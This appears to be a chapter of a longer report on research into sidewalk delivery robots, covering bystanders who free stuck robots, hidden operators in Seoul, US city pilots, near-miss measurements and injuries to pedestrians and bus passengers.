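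## How passers-by and workers keep delivery robots moving

Delivery robots face weather, curbs and traffic that airport cleaning robots don't, and when one gets stuck, the nearest person who can free it is often a stranger. One winter, a police patrol in Tallinn, Estonia, stopped for a robot struggling in the snow at a crosswalk. According to Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn*, the robot got free just as an officer went to help, and the police then held up traffic so it could cross. They asked the public to "be humane towards the robots, too".

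Anna Dobrosovestnova, a doctoral researcher at the Technical University of Vienna, saw a video of a police officer helping a robot in Tallinn, probably the same one. She changed her family's Christmas plans in 2021 to study how people there treated Starship's robots.

### Robots stuck in the snow

*With a Little Help of Humans* (Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss, 2022) combined three kinds of evidence. Dobrosovestnova watched the streets for one to two hours on each of four days, either waiting near a supermarket where about ten robots were parked or following one to its customer. She also ordered three deliveries, walked behind each robot for 20 minutes to an hour, and took notes on her own reactions. Finally, she collected 194 posts about the robots from Instagram, Facebook and Twitter.

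She saw people help a robot five times. Three times the robot was stuck in snow, and a passer-by cleared the snow with a foot or gently pushed the robot. Somebody also moved an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and somebody else pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing.

Dobrosovestnova saw five cases in four to eight hours, or roughly one an hour, but this doesn't reliably show how often the robots needed help in general. Heavy snow covered the streets on two of the four days, and we can't calculate a rate per delivery without knowing how many trips she watched. In her doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters*, Dobrosovestnova (2025) admits that a lone observer's count of people's reactions would mostly measure the observer's ability to notice them. The posts show that other people helped too. One person had freed a robot that asked for help in a synthetic voice, and another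 had rescued three in a day. But people post about what amuses them, so the posts don't give a rate either.

Starship could have learned how its robots cope with snow on any snowy parking lot, and presumably did, since it has engineers in Tallinn. But it was surprised that people helped the robots. Unusually, the developers themselves described what their preparations had missed. Three of them told Dobrosovestnova in August 2022 that they had worried people would reject or destroy the robots, and one said he had never thought about people helping until he saw it happen. The company added the spoken request for help, which a remote operator triggers, only after that.

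### Why strangers help, and who gains

Many of the posts called the robots cute, and some people felt sorry for them. In 2022 and 2023, Dobrosovestnova interviewed 15 passers-by, twelve in Tallinn and three in Cambridge, England, along with staff from six shops and cafés that used the robots. The passers-by often helped more out of concern for other people than because they found the robots cute or pitied them. Some thought of the customer waiting for the delivery. One mother wanted to set an example for her children and felt that walking past a stuck robot might be impolite. Others had hesitated at first because they were afraid of breaking something or getting an electric shock. Dobrosovestnova acknowledges that all the interviewees liked the robots, so the interviews are little evidence of how people who see a stuck robot and keep walking think.

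Some posters objected to helping at all. "Don't give free labor to the company that owns the robots," one wrote. Another wondered whether the voice asking for help belonged to the robot or to "a low-wage worker asking remotely". Dobrosovestnova takes the objection seriously. If work is whatever produces economic value, someone who pushes a robot out of the snow has done a little unpaid work for a company that charges for the delivery. The push takes the passer-by a few seconds, while sending an employee might take half an hour, so the company can gain much more than the helper loses.

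The developers replied, in effect, that they would rather not need the help. One of them said that Starship sends its robots around crossings with a push button, even if the detour adds five minutes, because nobody can count on a willing stranger being there. The robots can't have avoided every such crossing, since researchers filmed a person in England pressing the button for a Starship robot during that same month or the following seven.

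Some help also makes things worse. A robot can lose track of its position when a passer-by lifts it back onto its path, because its wheels are off the ground. In Estonia, a 2017 change in the law required drivers to give way to robots at crossings, but the robots would not move while they detected headlights, so the driver and the robot waited for each other.

### Making way on English streets

Freeing a stuck robot attracts attention, and people photograph it. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) looked instead at what people do when nothing remarkable seems to be happening. They recorded about 12 hours of video of Starship robots in Milton Keynes and Northampton, England, on three days between August 2022 and March 2023. They followed robots from the shop to the customer on deliveries they had ordered, as well as any others they came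 across. Pelikan also spent a week taking notes in Tallinn to check whether the same things happened there.

Most people paid the robots little attention but made room for them. Two people walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. Another person, caught between a robot and a lamppost, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. Pelikan and colleagues count even these small adjustments as accommodation work.

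People who work on the street did more to keep the robots moving. A restaurant worker was setting out traffic cones by an open basement door when a robot approached. He put off placing a cone and pulled his trolley closer several times as the robot turned one way and then the other. For about ten seconds, the worker gave up part of his safety routine, and the robot's operator would have had no reason to notice.

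A window cleaner stopped work and made room for a robot. A person would probably have hurried through the gap, but the robot seemed to slow down. The cleaner said "come on, then" and "hurry up", and gave it a little kick. Someone who saw only the kick might have recorded it as abuse, although the cleaner was trying to help the robot along.

These people had to guess what the robot would do next, and they sometimes guessed wrong because they expected it to move like a person. One pedestrian was walking behind a robot at the same speed when it reached some markings on the ground and braked so hard that its back wheels lifted. The pedestrian almost tripped over it. Pelikan and colleagues saw many such moments and experienced some themselves. Like the cleaning robots in the airport, the robot got in someone's way because it was trying to avoid an obstacle. A collision log would not include this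 near miss.

Ordinary objects also delayed the robots. Scaffolding stopped one for a minute, and trash bins put out for collection repeatedly stopped a robot for 30 seconds to more than a minute each time. Engineers could easily put bins on a test course, but they would need local knowledge to realize that bins fill a whole street one day a week.

Like the selected clips from the airport, the video cannot show how often people have to make way or how they feel about it. Pelikan and colleagues warn that accommodation does not imply acceptance. A driver who brakes for a robot may look considerate on camera and still resent its presence. One man told Dobrosovestnova that when he first saw a robot crossing the street, he wanted to drive over it because he resented a private company cluttering public space.

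### Hidden workers in Seoul

EunJeong Cheon and Do Yeon Shin followed delivery robots in two districts of Seoul, where the South Korean government had exempted the robots from some traffic rules. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, first presented at a conference in 2025, explains their method of walking alongside the robots and reports early findings. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026) examines who does the work behind a delivery. Both papers appear to draw on the same two weeks of fieldwork, so agreement between them does not make the findings more certain.

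The first district was a crowded business area where two to five robots at a time carried food from five shops to six pick-up points. The second was quieter, on the edge of the city, with ten shops and 31 pick-up points. The researchers spent a week in each and report more than 120 hours of fieldwork. That total probably counts both researchers' time, because the robots ran only from 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays, about 70 hours in two weeks. The researchers interviewed the robots' field operators, people at 15 participating businesses (apparently all of them) and more than 30 others who shared the street with the robots.

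The field operators followed the robots on foot, in casual clothes and face masks that helped them blend into the crowd. They used smartphones and controllers to change a robot's route or speed and to deal with faults. When a customer came to collect an order, the operator hid in a nearby building and came out only if the customer had trouble. In the morning, operators manually drove the robots to the places where the robots waited for orders.

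Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". They do not report how often the operators intervened, so it is unclear how much help the robots needed. A building manager told them that he assumed it was a "test day" when he saw a young man following a robot, which suggests that some robots ran without an escort.

Shop staff took over work that delivery riders used to do. A rider comes in to pick up the order, but staff had to carry the food outside and load it into the robot. They also entered preparation times in a separate app and divided large orders between several robots. If they took too long to open the robot's lid, the app kept beeping and then somebody called them. One person working alone at the counter could not keep up with the alerts.

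One shop owner took part for the publicity, since the robot carried the shop's sticker and cost nothing. Another found it hard to refuse because the robot company's employees had been regular customers since the shop opened. The shops' participation is therefore weak evidence that the robots saved them work.

On the sidewalk, people almost always gave way. If someone was in front of a robot, it honked or a recorded voice asked to be let past. Cheon and Shin call this expectation that people will yield "robot privilege". They noticed that when the obstacle was a dog, a box or another robot, the robots stayed silent and went around it. Honking only at people is practical in that a box can't move, but a robot that can go around a box can presumably go around a person too, at least when there is room, so the company had chosen to make people move. The robots couldn't always go around objects,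 though, and a shopkeeper said that when a parked bicycle blocked a robot, it just waited until someone moved the bicycle.

People who worked on the street learned the robots' routines and planned around them. One delivery driver knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime and moved his cart aside for them. This is also accommodation work, and it is even harder to notice than a pedestrian's sidestep because it happens before the robot arrives.

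Researchers have rarely studied the work from the paid workers' point of view. *Designing for Robot Wranglers* (2026), a review of research on the people who tend robots, found so few detailed first-hand accounts that it added its authors' own experiences, some of them imagined. Pelikan and colleagues did not study remote operators, who are particularly hard to reach. Dobrosovestnova got permission from Starship's legal and personnel departments to interview some, but few were interested, and several who agreed did not turn up. This is a serious gap because a remote operator's decision can matter a great deal, as it did in a crash in Chicago.

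### Whether helping is a burden

Many people clearly don't find helping a robot a chore. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, passers-by could look through a peephole in the robot at a screen that showed what it was unsure about. In 27 of the 29 cases in which someone helped, the helper had looked through it. Groups giggled, called the robot cute and cheered it on. One person cleared away some leaves, then went back to the peephole to tell the robot they were gone. People tended to stay to see what the robot would do with their advice.

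Making way is also a normal part of walking in a town. A woman in Cambridge told Dobrosovestnova that she would step aside for a robot on a narrow sidewalk just as she would for a person. As with the cleaning robot in the German station, researchers would need to compare how much room people make for robots with how much they make for one another to judge the burden. Some shop staff in Seoul preferred the robots to delivery riders, because they were tired of dealing with people all day or felt uneasy watching riders wait under time pressure.

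*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) goes further and presents robots designed to ask playfully for help. This may be cheaper than building a robot that never gets stuck, and it seems harmless if people enjoy helping. Dobrosovestnova, however, argues that a company that makes its robot look needy or turns helping into a game is manipulating people into working for it.

How much this matters depends on how easily people can refuse. A passer-by who clears leaves for a robot chooses to help and can stop at any time, but the person alone at the counter in Seoul could not ignore the alerts. A pedestrian who refuses to step aside has to stand in front of a honking robot, and several of Dobrosovestnova's interviewees pointed out that elderly people and wheelchair users can't always get out of the way.

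Enjoyment may also fade as robots become familiar, although the evidence from Seoul is mixed. The robots had been there for more than a year when Cheon and Shin arrived. Office workers going to lunch complained that the robots were in the way, but some patted them while walking back. People who worked on the street called the robots *giteukhada*, a Korean word meaning roughly "admirable", which older people often use to praise a child who has done an errand well.

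### What a completed delivery measures

Help from passers-by distorts the figures that companies publish, whether or not people enjoy giving it. Suppose a robot gets stuck on a share *s* of its trips, and passers-by free it in a share *h* of those cases. If nothing else goes wrong, it completes 1 − *s*(1 − *h*) of its deliveries. A robot that gets stuck on 5 percent of its trips in a busy street, where people free it four times out of five, completes 99 percent. In a quiet suburb where people free it only one time in five, the same robot completes 96 percent, so its failure rate is four times as high.

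These numbers are invented, but real ones have the same problem. Serve's claimed completion rate of 99.8 percent could describe robots that get stuck once in 500 trips and never get help, or robots that get stuck once in 50 trips and get help nine times out of ten. A city deciding whether to allow the robots would want to know which of these is true.

The need for hidden help can also affect which deliveries a company attempts. Some shops in Seoul stopped accepting robot orders at their busiest times because staff were too busy to attend to the robots. A completion rate leaves out deliveries that never began, so it would underrepresent the hours when the sidewalks were fullest and the robots were hardest to serve.

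Help from a passer-by does not always mean that the robot has failed, because a stuck robot sometimes frees itself. The robot in the police video got out of the snow by itself. Dobrosovestnova also watched a robot get stuck on a curb with one side hanging over the road. A cyclist stopped, hesitated, and was about to get off his bike when the robot freed itself. If he had been quicker, he would have seemed to rescue it. A fair count of failures would have to record how long the robot had been stuck and whether it was making progress.

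Help can also keep developers from learning what is wrong. One of the posts from Estonia argued that people in IT know helping is "the last thing to do", because developers need to find the bottlenecks to fix them. This is only partly right, since a robot can record that its wheels were spinning even if somebody then pushes it. But companies do not automatically notice what happens to their robots. Until about six months before the interviews, Starship learned that someone had broken a robot's flag only when the robot came back in the evening, after driving as much as 30 kilometers. One developer estimated that customers account for about 1 percent of people's encounters with the robots. The other people have no relationship with the company and, as he put it, no way to express their satisfaction.

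Cheon and Shin suggest that regulators require operators to publish how often people intervene and what the workers' conditions are. That would help most with paid staff, whose interventions the company can record in its own software. The software doesn't record a stranger kicking away some snow or a restaurant worker moving a trolley. To count those interventions, a company would have to review video from a random sample of trips, including trips on which nothing seemed to go wrong.

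Starship staff watched videos of people harassing the company's robots to see how the harassers reacted when a remote operator sounded a siren. The siren seemed to work, so the company made it automatic. Reviewing videos in the same way could show how often people free the robots or jump out of their way.

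## Pilots in four US cities and on an Arizona campus

Cities can run their own trials instead of relying on a company's figures. In 2021, Pittsburgh, San José, Detroit and Miami-Dade County in Florida tested delivery robots from Kiwibot, a startup that mainly delivered food on college campuses. The Knight Foundation, a charity, supported the pilots through a $5.25 million program. *Pilot results* (Carey, 2022) reports that the program was originally going to test robotaxis, but its plans changed because of the pandemic and shifts in the market for self-driving vehicles.

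*Piloting sidewalk Delivery Robots in Pittsburgh, Miami-Dade County, Detroit, and San Jose* (Howell, Steckler and Larco, 2022) found no reported pedestrian safety incidents in the pilots' more than 3,000 completed trips. The Knight Foundation's *New report outlines roadmap for cities to deploy autonomous delivery technology* presented this as evidence that the robots had operated safely.

### Broken sidewalks and short signals

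The four pilots had little in common apart from the robots. Kiwibot had worked in San José for about six months in 2020, so it had a map of part of downtown and a café to deliver for. In Pittsburgh, the robots offered meals from a food truck, household goods from a pharmacy and children's books from a library. Detroit's pilot lasted only three months because the city's permit came late. Miami-Dade's centered on demonstrations on three days that fall. Kiwibot planned up to ten robots and one human supervisor for each place, according to Robotics & Automation News.

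The robots struggled mostly with the streets. Streetsblog SF's *‘Pedestrian Delivery Robots’ Have a Lot of the Same Challenges As … Pedestrians* describes robots that got stuck or tipped over at obstructions in San José, and a Pittsburgh neighborhood where cracked sidewalks, overgrown bushes and parked cars kept them out. In Detroit, they had trouble crossing a very wide road before the light changed.

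These problems could have been found without a public trial. Cracked paving is easy to build on a test course. Measuring the road and timing the walk signal would have revealed the Detroit problem, because a robot moving at 1.5 meters per second needs 20 seconds to cross a 30-meter road. The cities did learn how common such places were. The official in charge of Pittsburgh's pilot told Carey that mapping the condition of the sidewalks had proved more valuable than the deliveries.

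There was little demand for the deliveries. *Sharing the Sidewalk* (Weinberg et al., 2023), a study of the Pittsburgh pilot, reports that residents placed nine orders in six months. Kiwibot simulated another 1,400 deliveries with empty robots so that more people would encounter them. San José's project lead said the city could not find an obvious use for the robots that benefited residents or local businesses.

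### What 3,000 clean trips can prove

Suppose that every trip has the same probability *p* of a pedestrian safety incident and that trips do not affect one another. A single trip then passes without an incident with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trips in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, we look for the *p* that would make such a record only 5 percent likely:

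(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This rule of thumb gave a limit of one accident in about 130 collections for Peccioli.

With 3,000 trips, the upper limit on the incident rate is 1 in 1,000. If the true rate had been higher, the pilots would have had at least a 95 percent chance of an incident. Lower rates remain possible, and they may still be too high for a large service. Starship had made some 10 million deliveries by April 2026, and a rate of 1 in 1,000 would have meant 10,000 incidents. A company would need about 3 million trips without an incident to rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence.

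Even the limit of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the trips were independent, which they weren't, because the same few robots kept driving the same routes. If a mistake in the map makes a robot stop in a dangerous place, it will do so on every trip through that place, and trips elsewhere will never reveal the mistake. As an extreme example, suppose the danger depended entirely on the route and the 3,000 trips covered 30 routes. The cities would then have only 30 independent observations, which could rule out only that more than about one route in ten had a dangerous spot.

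The calculation also assumes that somebody reports every incident. If people report only a fraction *r* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*rn*). At one report for every ten incidents, 3,000 trips without a report would rule out only rates above 1 in 100. San José forbade the robots to record anything, according to *Robots Among Us* (Alexander, 2022). This protected bystanders' privacy, but it also meant that nobody could search video for unreported incidents afterwards.

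The zero itself is in some doubt. Weinberg and colleagues list 17 incidents from the Pittsburgh pilot that involved outsiders. Seven people kicked a robot, and three flipped one or threw it into a dumpster. One robot collided with a vehicle and another with a seated café customer. The evaluators may not have counted a seated person as a pedestrian, or they may have counted only injuries. If the café collision counts, the same method gives a limit of about 4.7/*n*, or 1 in 630.

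Trip counts are a poor measure of exposure in these pilots because a robot on an empty street cannot hit anyone. Nico Larco, one of the evaluators, told Streetsblog SF that the lack of conflicts might reflect the small number of robots and the scarcity of pedestrians on some routes. In Pittsburgh, no more than three robots were ever out at once, and they mostly used wide or quiet sidewalks and stayed indoors in heavy rain and snow.

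### Watching the robots in Pittsburgh and San José

Weinberg and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University, watched the Pittsburgh robots for a total of 25 hours on 16 occasions between June and December 2021. They sat at café tables or walked along the route, but never walked behind a robot, so that people would not connect them with it. They also interviewed eight passers-by. The city let them observe in return for help with collecting and analyzing data, so they were not complete outsiders.

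Many people did not know why the robots were there, so they made up explanations. A woman at a bus stop told the people next to her that the robot carried pizza and that this seemed an expensive way to deliver it. Another woman there asked who owned it. A house painter had heard that the robots delivered mail for the post office. His colleague believed they all had cameras and would detect anyone touching them. Weinberg and colleagues call both painters' claims untrue, although Kiwibots do navigate with cameras.

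A construction worker said he had seen a robot go up and down the street all day without making a delivery. He was almost certainly right, because the robots carried nothing on more than 99 percent of their trips. The simulated orders gave the city more encounters to study, but they also made the robots look pointless to anyone who paid attention. A real delivery service might have made a better impression.

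The city had held ten outreach events, and each robot had a QR code on top that led to a page about the pilot. The observers never saw anyone scan the code, which would have required standing over the robot while it was stopped. The Knight Foundation credits the pilots with a model education program that helped residents understand the robots. That may be true of residents who attended the events.

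Curious children often stopped a robot. When one halted in front of a mother and her four children, all five gathered around it and bent down for a closer look. The group blocked the sidewalk for more than a minute while the mother tried to get the children moving again. On another day, two boys decided that a stationary robot was dead and pushed it about two feet. When a second robot arrived, they stood in front of it and asked if it could hear them. A Kiwibot employee eventually came over.

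A more dangerous situation arose when a woman with two small dogs stopped to photograph a robot, and the dogs barked and lunged at it. She stepped into the street to keep them away from it, and a cyclist had to swerve around her. Weinberg and colleagues write that they saw no collisions or near collisions, which is true if only encounters with the robot count. But the cyclist came close to a person who was in the road because of the robot, and the robot would have recorded an uneventful trip. A developer could easily bring barking dogs to a test course, but would have to watch the area around the robot to notice the cyclist.

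The robots also depended on people nearby to accommodate them. One robot approached a vacuum hose lying across the sidewalk, turned around, came back and tried again until a worker lifted the hose. Near the end of the pilot, a robot that had fallen into a grate sounded a siren and displayed "HELP ME". A woman on the phone nudged it out with her foot, saw the screen change to "THANK YOU" and took a picture. Others walked past stuck robots, and one man photographed one.

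Robots often got stuck in San José too. Alexander reports that graduate students observed them for nine hours downtown and three in a shopping mall. In the nine hours downtown, the robots got stuck nine times and tipped over three times, an average of one incident every 45 minutes. Bystanders helped every time, which partly explains how the robots could complete their trips despite so much trouble. When one robot got caught in wires on an active construction site, workers freed it. Alexander worries that people without the workers' training might take similar risks, for example on light rail tracks.

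The students also saw close calls with pedestrians, dogs, cyclists and cars, but no collisions. The close calls that worried them most involved fast-moving drivers and cyclists who did not notice a robot 20 inches (51 centimeters) high. But Streetsblog SF reported that drivers hit Kiwibots several times during the four pilots. Of 82 people the students surveyed, more than 80 percent felt safe or very safe around the robots, although many had never seen one in person.

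### A blocked curb ramp

The Pittsburgh observers rarely saw people with disabilities near the robots, but they interviewed a woman in a wheelchair who had met one in a crosswalk. She gave it the top score for safety because it stops for obstacles and doesn't move until the way is clear. Two years earlier in the same city, a robot that didn't move had trapped another wheelchair user in the road.

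On October 21, 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing Forbes Avenue in her power wheelchair while a Starship robot stood on the curb ramp on the other side. According to her account, excerpted by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, the robot did not cross with the pedestrians or move as the walk signal ran out. The traffic light turned green while she was still in the street. In a panic, she drove up the curb beside the ramp, which caused a painful jolt and could have left her stuck halfway.

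She described the incident on Twitter, and the university paused the robot tests within two hours. The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019) quotes Starship's explanation that its robots are meant to wait behind the ramp and that the map contained an error at this intersection. If so, Starship already knew that a robot should not wait on a ramp. It could have found the error without driving a robot, by using software to compare every waiting point on the map with the positions of the ramps.

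Starship also pointed to "positive and thorough" testing with disability organizations. Two of the three it named, Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute for the Blind, work with people who have lost their sight. A robot on a ramp is a different problem for someone who can't step off a curb than for someone who can. But blind people also have trouble with stationary robots. Girma (2020), who walks with a guide dog, waited for a delivery robot to recognize a pedestrian and roll away, but it didn't move.

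Two other wheelchair users reported blocked sidewalks that month, which a map error at one intersection does not explain. Heather Tomko told The Pitt News that a robot in the middle of a sidewalk had left her no room to pass on the same day as Ackerman's encounter. Alisa Grishman had reported a blocked sidewalk earlier in October, according to The Spoon's *Starship’s Robots Pulled from University of Pittsburgh After Accessibility Incident*. CBS News' *Food Delivery Robot Resumes Testing On Pitt Campus* reports that Starship changed its routes to leave more space at crosswalks and that the tests resumed. On a narrow sidewalk, however, a robot that keeps off the ramp may still block the way to it. Ackerman doubted that the change could work everywhere, because she could not think of a place for a robot to wait without causing this kind of problem.

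The robot never touched Ackerman, so a count of pedestrian safety incidents limited to collisions or injuries would leave her out, although she was in more danger than someone whose leg a slow robot bumps. *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that some people accused her of "whining" because no car had hit her.

An incident-free record is also much weaker evidence of safety for a small group than for pedestrians in general. If one trip in 50 involved a wheelchair user who needed a ramp at the same time as the robot, the 3,000 trips in the four cities would have included 60 such encounters. Having no incidents in 60 encounters rules out only incident rates above 1 in 20. The actual number of encounters may have been lower, since the Pittsburgh observers saw so few.

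Han and colleagues asked 15 people with mobility disabilities, most of them wheelchair users, what they thought of sidewalk robots. The participants were responding to videos and pictures, so the study mostly shows their expectations rather than their experiences. All 15 worried about curb ramps, which are already scarce and which robots need too. Ten described having to back up, change their route or leave the sidewalk to let a robot through. One pointed out that his wheelchair sinks into wet grass. Fourteen of the 15 reacted negatively to a picture of several robots together.

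Participants also explained that stopping may not help, because the robot may stop exactly where a wheelchair needs to go. Steering around it takes physical effort and precision, especially in a manual chair, and there may not be enough room. Developers usually treat stopping as the polite and safe choice because people can then walk around the robot. Several participants wanted a button or voice command that would make a robot leave the sidewalk.

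The participants weren't against robots in general, and 80 percent were interested in using a delivery robot. In workshops where they designed robots with engineers and researchers, one pair came up with a robot that clears snow from sidewalks.

Han and colleagues also interviewed eight people who develop or study robots. One engineer said her company started with tasks that had a high impact and took little effort. Because it measured impact by the number of people affected, it addressed disabled people's needs late. She and others said companies tend to deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong, when hardware is harder to change. This fits what happened in Pittsburgh, where Starship reviewed its other intersections after Ackerman's tweet.

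Ackerman later co-wrote *Accessibility and The Crowded Sidewalk* (Bennett, Ackerman and colleagues, 2021), a study of delivery robots and rental scooters based on 24 interviews with residents, activists, officials and companies. The study argues that these devices put new obstacles on sidewalks that disabled activists had fought to make accessible. It also criticizes model legislation, promoted by Amazon and FedEx, that gives robots the legal status of pedestrians. Pennsylvania has adopted that status and allows robots that weigh 500 pounds (227 kilograms) empty and travel at 12 miles per hour. Such a robot would carry about 130 times the kinetic energy of an empty Kiwibot at its top speed, so the Pittsburgh pilot is a poor guide to the robots the law permits.

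### Near misses at Northern Arizona University

Counting near misses yields more data than waiting for injuries. Gehrke, Russo and colleagues counted them on Northern Arizona University's Flagstaff campus for *Evaluation of Sidewalk Autonomous Delivery Robot Interactions with Pedestrians and Bicyclists* (2022). Starship had started there with a fleet of 30 robots in March 2019. The researchers attached cameras to poles at ten busy sites for five days in the fall of 2021, then reviewed 187 hours of video from mealtimes and breaks between classes.

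The researchers graded each encounter by its post-encroachment time, which is the number of seconds between one road user leaving the small area where their paths cross and the other entering it. If a pedestrian walking at a normal speed of 1.4 meters per second entered that area 1.2 seconds after the robot left, the pedestrian was about 1.7 meters away when the robot cleared it. The researchers ignored gaps of more than five seconds and left out people who approached a robot on purpose.

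They found 192 encounters with pedestrians or cyclists:

| Severity | Post-encroachment time | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.5 seconds or less | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Moderate | More than 1.5, up to 3 seconds | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Normal | More than 3, up to 5 seconds | 77 | 9 | 86 |

In 12 of the dangerous cases, the gap was zero. Northern Arizona University's *Got robot delivery?*, a summary for the public, states that this "means a collision occurred". The researchers themselves say that part of the person's body may instead have been directly above the robot, as when someone steps over it. The video therefore shows between zero and 12 collisions.

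The researchers also counted the robots at each site. If the hours of video were spread evenly over the sites, their averages imply about 3,000 robot passages, or one dangerous encounter for every 75. In the four cities, 3,000 trips produced no reported incident, even though a trip can cover many blocks and a passage covers only a few meters of path. Kiwibot's rate of dangerous encounters may have been lower, because the campus was busier and the robots there came from another company. But the four cities could still have had many near misses without a reported incident.

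"Dangerous" is a strong word for some of these encounters. Gehrke and colleagues took their thresholds from research on cars and bicycles, and they concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. In 1.5 seconds, a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels 21 meters, while a Starship robot at its campus speed of 4 miles per hour travels less than 3 meters and would do far less damage. A student who is used to the robots may also walk close behind one without concern. Post-encroachment time measures the time between one party leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and does not account for weight, speed or whether the person was paying attention. Gehrke and colleagues do not estimate how many near misses occur for each injury, although a delivery robot later injured someone at Arizona State University.

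The measure is more useful for comparing places. One site with a wide path and no intersections had more than 200 pedestrians every 15 minutes and no encounters. Another, where several paths met, had about 60 pedestrians every 15 minutes and 55 encounters, 14 of them dangerous. The second site also had more than twice as many robots, but that alone cannot account for the difference. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a more severe grade were nearly six times as high when the robot reached the crossing point first. They were about half as high when the robot and the person approached from opposite directions, probably because people could see the robot from farther away.

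Gehrke and colleagues recommend routes that run alongside pedestrians and avoid busy crossings. Starship could have tested in advance how its robots behave where two paths cross, but identifying the problem crossings required observation on the campus. With counts of the people and robots at each site, a simulation might have predicted much of the pattern.

Pedestrians often moved out of the robots' way, swerving in 105 of their 169 encounters. In a separate survey in April 2022, 71 percent of respondents said they had changed their path because of a robot.

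That survey covered 522 people, nearly all of them aged 18 to 24. As pedestrians, 61 percent were comfortable sharing paths with the robots and 12 percent were uncomfortable. But among those who gave an opinion as cyclists, 28 percent were comfortable and 32 percent were uncomfortable.

The respondents also watched four short videos, filmed from the point of view of a pedestrian or cyclist heading straight for a robot and swerving about three seconds or about one second before they would have collided. Most respondents remained comfortable or neutral about the pedestrian's late swerve, but more were uncomfortable than comfortable with the cyclist's. Those who had previously changed their path for a robot were less comfortable with either late swerve. Gehrke and colleagues call these times post-encroachment times too, but they measure how long before a potential collision the person swerved,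 so the answers can't be matched directly to the encounters on the campus video.

The researchers recruited respondents in the two student unions where the robots pick up food. About three-quarters had ordered from a robot at least once, so people who had met the robots only as bystanders were a minority. Respondents who ordered more often tended to be more comfortable with the pedestrian's late swerve. A survey at the bike racks, where robots and cyclists often met in the video, might well have produced a less favorable result.

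## Injuries to bystanders in Tempe and Tallinn

In September 2023, a Starship robot on Arizona State University's Tempe campus allegedly backed into Trudy Perez, a parking attendant, and knocked her down. In October 2026, another Starship robot crossed a street in Tallinn on a red light, and a city bus braked so hard that standing passengers fell.

### A parking attendant in Tempe

Perez was 73 and working near a parking garage. According to Futurism's retelling of the police report, she waited for the robot to drive past and had started to cross the sidewalk when it suddenly reversed into her. In the officer's account, quoted in 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, the robot begins to drive away, then "abruptly goes into reverse again and heads toward" Perez, who is still on the ground.

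Among later accounts, the headline of *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) describes the robot as striking her repeatedly, and *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as allegedly ramming her again and again as she tried to get up. The passage from the police report describes a second approach but not a second blow, so the claim that the robot hit her twice remains an allegation.

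The extent of her injuries is also unsettled. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), the officer noted a cut on her arm, while Perez says doctors later diagnosed a spinal fracture. Her lawyers say it left her with a lifelong impairment. The accounts are compatible, because the officer could not have seen a fracture.

Starship gave the police video from the robot. One of its employees also asked for Perez's details to offer her the company's insurance information and "promo codes" for discounts on deliveries. It is unclear whether she received any. Companies often use such codes to placate customers whose orders went wrong, and Starship may not have had a separate procedure for someone who had never placed an order.

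ASU Police filed the incident as a "field contact," a heading that also covers petty offenses and found property, and closed the case on September 22, 2023. A search of police statistics for robot collisions would probably have missed it. The public learned of it in 2024, after 404 Media requested the report under public records law. The Verge's *You might get offered promo codes* (2024) followed, and the AI Incident Database now lists the case as *Incident 813*. All these accounts go back to the same police report, so they do not corroborate one another.

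### What the lawsuit might reveal

Perez is suing Starship for strict product liability and negligence, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong* (2026). For strict liability, she has to show that a defect made the robot unreasonably dangerous and caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. For negligence, she has to show that Starship failed to take reasonable care, so it matters what the company knew about reversing, and when.

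To test for this hazard, an engineer only has to put a dummy behind the robot and tell the robot to back up. Starship has probably done this. The robot may have passed with a dummy that was already in place but failed with a person who stepped into the space just after it had driven by. Or the engineers may have known about a weakness and thought it rare. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so the lawsuit could bring out Starship's test records unless the two sides settle first.

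The published accounts do not make clear whether the software or a remote operator put the robot into reverse. Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer interviewed by KYMA, says Arizona law requires a human to monitor each delivery robot remotely and the company to carry at least $100,000 of insurance on it. If an operator reversed the robot, testing the software alone could not have exposed the problem. Starship would have needed to test what operators can see behind the robot and how quickly their commands reach it.

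Perez let the robot go first and walked behind it, as most people do when a vehicle crosses their path. This would have looked fairly safe by post-encroachment time, the measure used for near misses in Flagstaff. If she had reached the robot's path four seconds after it left, the researchers would have graded the encounter as normal. The measure covers only the time between the robot leaving and the pedestrian arriving, and does not account for the chance that the robot will come back.

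### A bus and a red light in Tallinn

The Tallinn crash happened at about 6 p.m. on Monday, October 26, 2026, where Luise and Tehnika streets meet. Starship had developed the robot and was operating it for Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company. Tallinn Transport, the municipal bus company, said that the robot entered the crosswalk against a red light, the driver braked sharply, and standing passengers fell (Daily Baltic, *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers*, 2026). The bus and robot still collided. A camera on the bus recorded the impact (Kaper, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, 2026), and BRF's *Estland* reports that the bus hurled the robot across the road.

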